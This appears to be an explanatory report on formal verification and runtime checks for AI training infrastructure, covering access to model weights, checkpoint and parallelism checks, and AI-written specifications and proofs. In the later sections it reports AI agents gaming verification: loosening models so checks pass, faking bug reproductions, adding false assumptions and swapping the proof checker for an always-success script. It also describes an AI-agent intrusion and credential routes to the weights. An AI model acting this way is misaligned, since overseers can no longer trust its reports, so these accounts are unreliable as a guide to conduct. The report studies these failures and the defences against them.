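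Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an argument like the one above, so the intrusion can test only the sample argument. None of its four proved steps covers business software, and all four could have remained true throughout the intrusion. The intrusion matters most for step 11. IT software often resets passwords and issues accounts, and employees sometimes paste credentials into messages. An intruder who found credentials for `model-serve` in that software or those messages could have read the weights, and the policy would have allowed it.

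Cathedral did not disprove the claim about the weights, but this is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so it may never have tried to reach the weights. However, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to other companies' products. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that it missed the rest.

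Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called the risk of connecting outside applications an enormous problem for everyone. To cover this risk, the sample argument needs another step stating that no business application holds credentials for either role or has a connection that leads to one. Solvers can check the part of this claim that depends on cloud policies and network settings. For passwords in chat messages, the company has to search the messages and limit how long any credential works.

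### Do proofs improve audits?

One argument for proofs is that experts miss things. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System (2025)* describes a checker that determines whether programs can escape from a sandbox. Early versions wrongly accepted some unsafe programs because the developers had not realized that certain permitted processor instructions changed registers in unexpected ways. An auditor reading the code would probably have missed this too. The checker now has a formal proof.

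In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher, who led a large US military research program on verified software, argues that total security is the wrong goal. She compares security to locking a house and says most software today has its doors and windows wide open. By that standard, a proof that rules out one important route of attack is worth having even if other routes remain.

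People could mistake a narrow proof for a broad one, and AWS's own descriptions make this mistake easy. Mulligan said in the December 2025 announcement that the isolation engine behaves as specified "for all operations". The 2026 accounts list only some of them, even though the proof had grown by about 70,000 lines. Wilson's slides describe the white paper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads", but the engine runs only on Graviton5. An auditor who relied on either phrase could easily mark step 10 as proved for a GPU server.

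Isabelle can check every line of a proof, but someone still has to read the theorem and its definitions. If the company keeps these private, an auditor can't tell a strong theorem from a trivial one and should trust it no more than any other statement by the company. Wilson himself calls claims without assurance "veneer security". The company may have good reasons not to publish a full map of who can access the weights, but it can show the map to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

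Few auditors can read Isabelle or an SMT formula, but they can still test whether a check works. An auditor could add a third role to a copy of the `weights` policy and run the check, then remove `model-serve` and run it again. The first change should give an unapproved role read access, and the second should lock out an approved one. If the check passes both altered policies, its earlier passes are worthless as evidence.

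## Keeping specifications accurate while machine learning code changes

An auditor may accept a proof about software that engineers replace a month later. Training code seems especially unsuited to formal specifications because engineers change it constantly, many experiments last only a few days, and sometimes nobody has decided exactly what the code should do. If nobody updates a specification, its checks raise false alarms or, worse, keep passing while the real system fails, as checks on a model of DynamoDB's original DNS automation would have done.

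### How fast the code changes

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 stock-market filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company in August.

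These figures cover all of Anthropic's code, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it is for training. They also measure the amount of code, while a specification goes out of date only when the intended behavior changes. An agent could rewrite a data loader ten times, and the loader would still have to deliver every example once. Each rewrite could break that rule, which is a reason to check it automatically.

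*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about training code. It describes a system of the same name that Amazon uses to check training software before a long run. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems in 13 combinations of five models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error while the loss fell. New features of a particular model, such as an unusual type of layer, accounted for 28 of the 61. In a separate breakdown by location, 27 of the 61 had their cause in libraries that the frameworks depend on. Other teams release those libraries on their own schedules, so a framework's behavior can change even when its own code doesn't.

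Intended behavior can also be hard to define. Engineers sometimes change a calculation on purpose when they spread it over many GPUs. In some image models, for example, each GPU normalizes its own share of the data separately, because averaging across all the GPUs would take longer. A strict comparison with the original calculation would report this deliberate change as a bug.

### Rules that outlast the code

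One way to keep specifications accurate is to specify only the parts of a system that change slowly. Model code and experiments may change every week, but checkpoint formats, job states (such as queued, running or failed) and access rules should last longer. This is plausible for access rules, since a rule such as "only two roles may read the weights" doesn't depend on how many layers the model has. It is probably true of job states too, though there is little published evidence on either.

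Checkpoint formats are less stable than this answer assumes. The best test would be a count of format changes over several years in a framework such as PyTorch, which has its own distributed checkpoint system, but nobody seems to have published one. Wen and colleagues' results provide an indirect test. Fifteen of their 61 problems involved resuming from a checkpoint or converting it to another format, and ten of those were silent. In one case, the software loaded a model called gpt-oss-20b with some of its matrices transposed. The matrices were square, so their dimensions didn't change. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed Plumbline's test for stable training.

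The rules changed less than the formats did. Whatever the format, a resumed run must continue from exactly the state the earlier run saved. Plumbline compares each worker's state after loading with its state right after saving, bit by bit. To test the loading of a released model, it first fills every parameter with NaN, so any parameter the software fails to load stays NaN and is easy to spot. Wen and colleagues applied the same rules to all 13 combinations and changed only the code that connects each check to a framework. Engineers should look for stable rules even in parts of the software that change often.

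The resume check found that the optimizer for one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did not retain its step count when its state was in CPU memory. After the restart, the loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Ordinary variation between runs was at most 0.02%.

Two months is a short time to test durability. The connecting code also needs upkeep, because a comparison can cover only the kinds of state it was written to check.

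### When two GPUs should equal one

For the calculation itself, researchers often already maintain a usable specification, which is the model's code written as if for a single device. The parallel program should give the same result. Suppose two GPUs share a matrix multiplication. GPU 1 takes the first column of the left matrix and the first row of the right one, and GPU 2 takes the rest:

```
One device:   [1 2]  ×  [5 6]   =   [19 22]
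              [3 4]     [7 8]       [43 50]

GPU 1:        [1]    ×  [5 6]   =   [ 5  6]
              [3]                   [15 18]

GPU 2:        [2]    ×  [7 8]   =   [14 16]
              [4]                   [28 32]
```

Adding the two partial results gives the same answer as running the computation on one device. If a programmer forgets the addition, each GPU continues with incorrect values, but the program doesn't crash because the matrix still has the right dimensions.

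One correct example doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent. Let *f* be the single-device program and *g* the parallel one, including the step that combines the GPUs' results. They are equivalent if

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*.

Algebra can prove this. If the top row of the left matrix is (*a*, *b*) and the first column of the right one is (*e*, *h*), the top-left entry of their product is *ae* + *bh*. GPU 1 computes *ae* and GPU 2 computes *bh*, so adding their results gives the correct entry for any values.

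Computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. Bfloat16, a compact number format common in training, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A single device that adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right therefore gets 256. If GPU 1 holds the 256 and GPU 2 first adds the two 1s, the total is 258. The totals differ even though neither program has a bug. GPUs often add in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them.

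A test that compares the two programs' numbers therefore has to allow for some error, and a real bug may change them too little to fail the test. Comparing the programs' losses can also miss a bug. *TTrace* (2025) gives an example where the loss of a program with a silent bug stayed close to the correct program's loss for many steps.

Plumbline measures the rounding noise first. For each group of layers, it compares the gradient *g* from one training step with a more precise reference gradient *g*<sub>ref</sub>:

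*s* = ‖*g* − *g*<sub>ref</sub>‖ / ‖*g*<sub>ref</sub>‖

The check fails if *s* is more than four times the noise. The noise is either the difference between two runs of the same program or the difference between the reference at low and high precision, whichever is larger. In runs with no known defect, *s* reached 3.44 times the noise, which is close to the limit. In failed runs with a known defect, *s* was at least 4.35 times the noise. Since a run only fails if *s* is more than four times the noise, this doesn't show how many smaller bugs would pass.

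The check also needs an independent version of the model to compare with. One of the five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had none in the versions that Wen and colleagues tested, so Plumbline could not check its layers. The newest models are the most likely to lack one.

### Proving that the parallel program is right

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids rounding by using exact real numbers. It starts from the execution plan, which specifies what each GPU calculates and when the GPUs exchange data. It replaces the numbers in the plan and in the single-device model with symbols. An SMT solver then searches for values that would make the plan and the model produce different results.

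A large model has too many numbers for a solver to handle at once, so TrainVerify divides both programs into matching stages and checks each stage separately. It also shrinks the matrices, which works because matrix multiplication treats every entry in the same way. The dimension it sums over must stay at least two so that the smaller version still involves addition. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small matrices also holds at full size. They verified plans for models with up to 671 billion parameters, and the largest took up to half a day.

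This could prevent real bugs. Lu and colleagues found 79 past bugs in the public records of three training frameworks, all in how the software divided work among GPUs.

The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on each GPU, the communication library or rounding. It also assumes that the single-device model is right. If a researcher leaves out a layer by mistake, TrainVerify will still accept a plan that leaves out the same layer on all the GPUs. But researchers have no separate specification of the model to maintain. When they change the model, they generate a new plan and run the proof again. Someone still has to define any new operation for the solver, and the framework must record how it divided each matrix. Lu and colleagues had to modify their own framework to do this.

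*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* presents a faster tool called Scalify, which tries to prove that the single-device and parallel versions of a program produce equal outputs. It uses rules for rewriting one calculation as another, such as a rule that partial products add up to the full product. Scalify checked a model with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor. It also found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's machine learning frameworks and detected 17 of 19 older bugs that the researchers had recreated.

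Scalify's developers report that its basic set has 25 general rules and about 6,500 lines of code. Supporting sequence parallelism, another way of dividing work among GPUs, took two more rules and 30 lines. Harder cases could take much longer, and Scalify does not yet support pipeline parallelism, in which different GPUs hold different layers. When a rule is missing, Scalify may reject a correct program. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the work of writing rules by discovering them during the check.

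The researchers tested Scalify only on programs that run trained models. They expect it to work on training programs too, but those also calculate gradients and update the weights.

### Learning the rules from working programs

Some bugs appear only during a real run. In 2022, engineers spent three and a half months training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on 384 GPUs. They split most layers among several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of the small normalization layers. A bug in the optimizer limited the size of updates to these layers only on the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the bug for ten days.

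The broken invariant is easy to state: the copies must match. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, argue that developers can't realistically write and maintain such invariants by hand, because the frameworks change too quickly. Their tool, TrainCheck, infers them from programs that already work:

1. It runs small example programs, such as tutorials, and records their function calls and the state of the model and optimizer.
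2. It proposes invariants from a set of templates, such as "these two variables always match" or "this call always happens during that one".
3. For each proposal, it looks for a condition that separates the cases where the invariant holds from those where it fails. If it finds none, it drops the proposal.
4. It checks the remaining invariants during the real training run.

The third step was essential for BLOOM. In the example program, 38 pairs of parameters differed for every pair that matched, so a tool that looked only for common patterns would have missed the rule. TrainCheck inferred from a run on two GPUs that the copies must match when the engineers have not split the layer. When the researchers recreated the bug, TrainCheck detected it one step after it took effect.

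Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors. It caught 18, each within one training step of the trigger. Signal-based methods, which track values such as the loss, caught two. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs.

When TrainCheck learned invariants from five or six programs, fewer than 2% of those invariants raised false alarms in tests on programs without known bugs. Engineers may still see many false alarms. In one investigation, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant, some because it had treated a setting in the example program as a general rule.

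When a library changes, engineers can update the invariants by running TrainCheck on new examples. But TrainCheck infers invariants from how the examples behave, so a bug common to all of them could become a rule. The approach is weakest for new features, which have few examples. One of the 20 errors involved mixture-of-experts training, which only one of the 15 available tutorials for that framework used.

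TrainCheck is also a poor choice for finding checkpoint errors. It doesn't track variables inside functions, so one of the two errors it missed was in a function that saved checkpoints incorrectly. It works only on Python code and interferes with a common tool for speeding up PyTorch programs.

### What the checks cost

| | Design model | Reference model | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | TLA+ model of a database | ShardStore's models and tests | TrainCheck |
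| Building it | Two weeks to two months for one engineer | 21 months of experts' time in total | Up to 38 hours of computing |
| Running it | Seconds to days after a design change | Automated tests after each code change | Usually under 2% of training time |
| Sign that it is out of date | Often none | Tests fail | False alarms |
| Main weakness | Doesn't check the code | Covers only what the tests try | Covers only what the examples do |

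These examples differ too much in size for a strict comparison. The reference model for checkpoints needed only four operations, so a team could probably build and test it in far less time than ShardStore's models took. ShardStore's own engineers took over most updates to its models, so upkeep doesn't have to depend on experts. Brooker and Desai point out that a team can get more from the effort of writing one specification by using it to check the design, judge test results and monitor the running system.

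A runtime check slows training for as long as it is on. Jiang and colleagues measured a 2% slowdown on machines with at most eight GPUs, and it could be higher on a large cluster. At 2%, a run as long as BLOOM's would take about two days longer, so the check is worthwhile if it saves more time than that. A team could reduce the slowdown by turning the check on only for the first few hundred steps after each code change, but the check would then miss bugs that take longer to appear.

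For any check, suppose building it takes *B* days of work and keeping it current takes *U* days per code change. Each change has a probability *p* of introducing a bug that the check would catch, and such a bug would otherwise waste *L* days. Over *n* changes, the check is worth building if

*n* × (*pL* − *U*) > *B*.

With made-up values of *B* = 10, *L* = 5, *p* = 5% and *U* = 0.05, the check has saved as much time as it took to build and maintain after 50 changes. If upkeep rises to a quarter of a day per change, the check never makes up the time spent building it. Stable rules keep *U* low, and AI models that draft specifications could reduce both *B* and *U*.

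A research team that trains models for weeks should start by checking that a resumed run has exactly the state it saved. This rule rarely changes, and checking it needs only a short run. The team should also compare one training step with the same step on a single device whenever somebody changes how the GPUs divide the work. Inferred invariants make sense for long runs that use well-established features. A design model makes more sense for the engineers who maintain restart software for the whole company, because every run depends on that software and its design probably changes less often than the models do.

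None of these checks is worth the effort for an afternoon's experiment on one GPU, since the researcher can run it again. They also help little when nobody can yet say what the correct result would be. Access rules should still apply to such experiments, because even a short script can copy the weights to the wrong bucket.

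## Specifications and proofs written by AI models

In earlier projects, Cheng and colleagues spent months writing TLA+ specifications that matched the code of large systems such as ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates clusters. Specula, their system of AI agents, writes and checks such a specification in a median of 3.7 hours, for about $57 in AI usage.

AI models can find bugs, prove properties they are given, and choose which properties a system should have. They already find bugs well and are quickly getting better at proofs. There is much less evidence that they choose properties well, and a successful check of the wrong property can be worthless.

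### How Specula finds bugs

1. An agent reads the code, documents, bug reports and change history, and lists the invariants the system should satisfy, with evidence for each.
2. It writes a TLA+ model of the code, with detail only where an invariant depends on it. It then derives smaller models of risky situations, such as those involving code that developers have fixed several times.
3. It adds logging to the real code, runs it, and uses trace validation to compare the logs with the model.
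4. It runs TLC on the smaller models to look for violations.
5. The agent tries to make the real program follow the steps TLC found, often by adding delays that force the order of events, and saves the result as a test.

A failure in step 3 or step 5 often sends the agent back to correct its earlier work. All 48 systems that Cheng and colleagues checked needed repairs to their models, and 36 needed changes to their invariants. Of the violations that reached step 5, 47.5% were real bugs, and 48.8% led the agents to correct the model or an invariant. Without step 5, developers would have received about one false report for every real one.

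One of the bugs was a deadlock in libgomp, the library that programs compiled with GCC use to split work among threads. Threads that reach a barrier wait there for the others, and sleep if they have nothing to do. Two pieces of code wake a sleeping thread, and both should also set a flag showing that tasks are pending, but one of them didn't. If an outside thread finished a certain kind of task when all the others were already asleep, the thread it woke could go back to sleep with work still waiting, and the program would hang.

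The bug dated from 2021. GCC developers had asked the team to check a new, faster barrier. Specula found one bug in the new code and this one in the old code. The run took about six hours, and people spent another hour and a half reviewing the results. A carefully timed delay in the outside thread made the deadlock happen every time.

Specula found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, in runs of 1.4 to 9.9 hours. Developers already knew about 42 of them. The agents found about a fifth of the bugs while reading and modeling the code, much as AWS engineers found many bugs while writing P specifications. Cheng and colleagues have reported 89 bugs, of which developers have confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

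More than half of the confirmed bugs come from three of the 48 systems: 15 from Autobahn, a research prototype, and 24 from two libraries that implement the same security protocol. Developers had not yet confirmed any of the 15 bugs in MongoDB. A test that reproduces a suspected bug in the real code is strong evidence that the behavior can happen, but the developers still have to decide whether it is wrong.

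Specula's results depend on both its process and a strong AI model. On five of the systems, Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs with Specula, three with only the standard TLA+ tools, and two with no special tools. Specula found only ten of the 62 bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Bug finding at AWS and Anthropic

AWS has a similar system, Project C2, which combines AI models with automated reasoning tools. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, reports that it found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, including complex race conditions, and that AWS shared fixes with the maintainers. Brooker explains that three machines agreeing on a single value can process one round of messages in more than 90,000 orders, which is too many for a person or an AI model to think through unaided. Specula's results on the five systems support this claim.

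AWS also uses the technique on Aurora, DynamoDB and EBS, and has opened it to a limited number of customers. The 800 bugs average about 36 per project, compared with about five per system for Specula, but the two teams may count bugs differently, and AWS is promoting a product. Brooker more usefully observes that these bugs tend to cluster in code that handles errors and failures, which is nearly all that restart and checkpoint recovery code does.

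Engineers can also find bugs with a much simpler setup. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal methods company, accept that the bugs are real but point out that such a run doesn't prove the code correct.

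### When an agent weakens the specification

An agent can make a failing check pass by changing what the check requires. For instance, when Specula's trace validation fails, the agent should find where its model of the code is wrong. It is easier to loosen the model until it allows almost any behavior, because a model that allows every behavior matches every log.

Specula's agents made this kind of mistake with Kudu, a database whose servers keep identical logs using Raft. A server that receives entries from its leader should delete its own later entries only if they conflict with the new ones. To make the model match an execution trace, an agent changed it so that the server always deleted its later entries. Trace validation then passed, but in the changed model a delayed message could erase an entry the servers had already committed.

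TLC exposed the error because one invariant requires any two servers to agree on every committed entry. Specula combines the two checks so that the model can be neither too strict nor too loose:

runs in the logs ⊆ runs the model allows ⊆ runs the invariants allow

A formal model that allows too little should fail trace validation, which compares the model with recorded executions of the system. One that allows too much should fail model checking, which tests whether the behaviors the model allows satisfy the required properties.

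These checks can still miss a bug. Suppose TLC reports the late-acknowledgement bug in a model of the checkpoint coordinator, and the agent wrongly blames the model and changes it so that acknowledgements never arrive late. Trace validation will reject the change only if one of the logs contains a late acknowledgement, and late acknowledgements are rare. Otherwise both checks pass and the model no longer contains the bug, though the code still does. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can differ from the code in ways their checks miss.

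Agents can also cheat when reproducing bugs. Specula forbids them to put the running program into an illegal state by hand. With Sonnet 4.6, agents broke this rule for six of 39 false alarms, "reproducing" bugs that didn't exist. Cheng and colleagues saw no such violations with Opus 4.8.

The invariant can also be worthless. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to write TLA+ specifications, using TLC's verdicts in the reward. A model trained this way could learn to write the invariant TRUE, which holds in every state of every system, so checking it can't reveal an error.

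To prevent this, Spencer and colleagues alter each invariant slightly and run TLC again. For a counter that runs from 0 to *N*, they might change "the count is between 0 and *N*" to "the count is between 1 and *N*". TLC should now find a violation, because the count can be 0. If it doesn't, the invariant probably had no content, and the specification fails the test.

The trained model wrote specifications that passed TLC for 9 of 30 problems (30%), and all nine also passed this test. Open-weight models without the training averaged 8.6% in an earlier study of similar problems. An alternative training method did produce one specification whose invariant was always true.

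The test catches empty invariants but can miss irrelevant ones. In the checkpoint model, the invariant `1 ≤ attempt` holds in every state. If the tester reverses the inequality, TLC finds a violation after the first restart, so the invariant passes the test even though it doesn't check whether a manifest's shards belong together.

### Proving a given property

Engineers sometimes already have a suitable property to prove. Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds random inputs to open-source libraries through small test programs, and each program implies the property that no input makes it crash. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem announced that Claude had turned many of these tests into proofs.

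Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs for 123 libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 lines per test program. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

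That is more than 500 times the length of the models and proofs for AWS's isolation engine. What the proofs establish has several limits:

- The proofs cover the code that these test programs reach, which may not be the whole library.
- They apply to inputs smaller than 64 MB. If 16,384 GPUs each save an equal part of a 14-terabyte checkpoint, each shard is about 850 MB.
- They assume a model of Linux running on RISC-V processors, while most cloud servers use x86 or Arm.
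- They don't show that the answers are right. A library that loads the wrong numbers without crashing satisfies the property.

The processor limit may not last. About a week later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about an x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to cover such a program's behavior from start to finish (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). AI models helped with the work, guided by experts. The team verified compiled code, as Anthropic and Theorem did, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being correct.

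Proofs about distributed designs are still harder for AI models. *TLAPS-Bench* contains 265 properties to prove, from 95 TLA+ specifications of real systems and protocols. The best model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 sampled properties (44%). The agents had to find the strengthened invariants themselves, and they used TLC to discard wrong guesses before attempting a proof. The benchmark excludes properties that have become too easy for the best models, so the score may understate how well AI would do on a typical design.

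The developers have also had agents prove properties that nobody had formally proved before, including properties of three write-ahead logs, which databases use to recover after a crash. Engineers had only model-checked these designs. The checkpoint protocol needed an induction over just three facts, so agents can probably write a proof of that size.

Some agents in the benchmark tried to pass without a valid proof:

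| What the agent did | How the benchmark prevents it |
|---|---|
| Added a false assumption, from which any statement follows | Agents can't edit the specification or add assumptions |
| Relied on a helper statement without proving it | Every helper statement needs its own proof |
| Replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success | A clean copy of the checker grades the final proof |

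An auditor who receives an AI-written proof should take the same precautions. The proof is then as good as one written by a person.

In an interview with All Things Distributed, Byron Cook says AWS spent ten years proving properties of its policy interpreter, cryptography and network protocols. AWS can now use the same properties and tools to check changes that AI agents make. The agents don't have to choose the properties, because AWS's engineers already chose them.

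### Choosing the right property

A verifier can accept a program even though nobody has stated what the program should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which an AI model writes solutions to programming problems in Dafny. On one standard set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. For these programs, Dafny confirmed properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the main fault was treating "verified" as a measure of correctness.

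Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Of the programs that passed, 11% on one set of problems and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. The researchers illustrate the problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

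*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports more favorable results for the specifications themselves. When AI models wrote specifications for C functions, 92% of the preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behavior, although the verifier accepted only 31.4% of the results. In about 9% of cases, the models also changed the code's behavior, so even a successful proof would not have applied to the original code.

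Specula infers most of its invariants from the system it is checking, and 87% of them cite code or comments as evidence. Inferring invariants this way can be right when a system deliberately departs from the standard protocol. In standard Raft, a committed entry must be in durable storage, but MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory. Specula found this decision in MongoDB's change history and used a weaker invariant, which avoided a false alarm.

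The same reasoning could lead an agent to accept a bug. The system in *LayerCheck* deliberately restores old and new layers together, so an agent modeling it should drop the rule that everything in a checkpoint comes from the same moment. If an agent saw the coordinator publish a mixed checkpoint and dropped the rule there too, it would write the bug into the specification. An agent that has only the code can't always tell whether the developers intended what the system does.

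An AWS study, Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, looks at how to translate a person's intention into logic safely. An AI model first suggests several formulas, and a solver ranks them from strictest to loosest. For the `weights` bucket, the suggestions might include these:

```
Strict:   the role is approved and the network is vpc-1
Loose:    the role is approved
```

The method starts with a strict rule that meets the intention and loosens it one step at a time. Before each step, an AI model answers a question only about what would change, in this case whether the company means to let approved roles read the weights from outside `vpc-1`. An intruder can get in only if the model wrongly answers yes. If it wrongly answers no, the rule stays too strict and somebody complains.

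On 20 security requirements that experts reviewed, this method never chose a formula that was too weak. Choosing the most common suggestion gave a formula that was too weak in five cases. Asking the AI model about each whole formula instead of each change also did so in five cases, and in six more the model rejected every suggestion. On another 152 requirements, the step-by-step method made at least three unsafe choices. The method reduces mistakes but, like AutoCedar, still depends on somebody's judgment of what the requirement means.

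Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing specifications and assumptions becomes the main difficulty. Their company sells this expertise, but the evidence supports their claim. Engineers can keep this manageable for model weights and checkpoints by writing the few most important properties themselves and leaving the rest to AI.

### Tests on software close to AI training

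None of Specula's 48 systems trains or serves AI models or saves their checkpoints, and the Claude Agent SDK has no part in training.

Several of the 48 systems are nevertheless close to those in a training cluster. Specula found bugs in all five modules it checked in SONiC, an operating system for data center switches. One module reported that a switch had recovered from a restart when a component it depended on had not yet restored its state. This is much the same fault as in the Azure gateways, which counted as healthy before they had loaded their settings.

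The two libraries with a combined 24 confirmed bugs implement SPDM, a protocol that a device can use to prove its identity to its host computer. Nvidia's GPUs use SPDM in their protected mode, so bugs in SPDM code could affect attestation, although Cheng and colleagues don't link any of these bugs to a GPU. PyTorch can use libgomp for parallel work on ordinary processors, but the deadlock occurs only with a special type of task that a simple parallel loop doesn't create.

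Specula's developers say it works with any programming language. The systems they tested are written in seven languages, including C++, Java and Rust, but not Python, which most training software uses.
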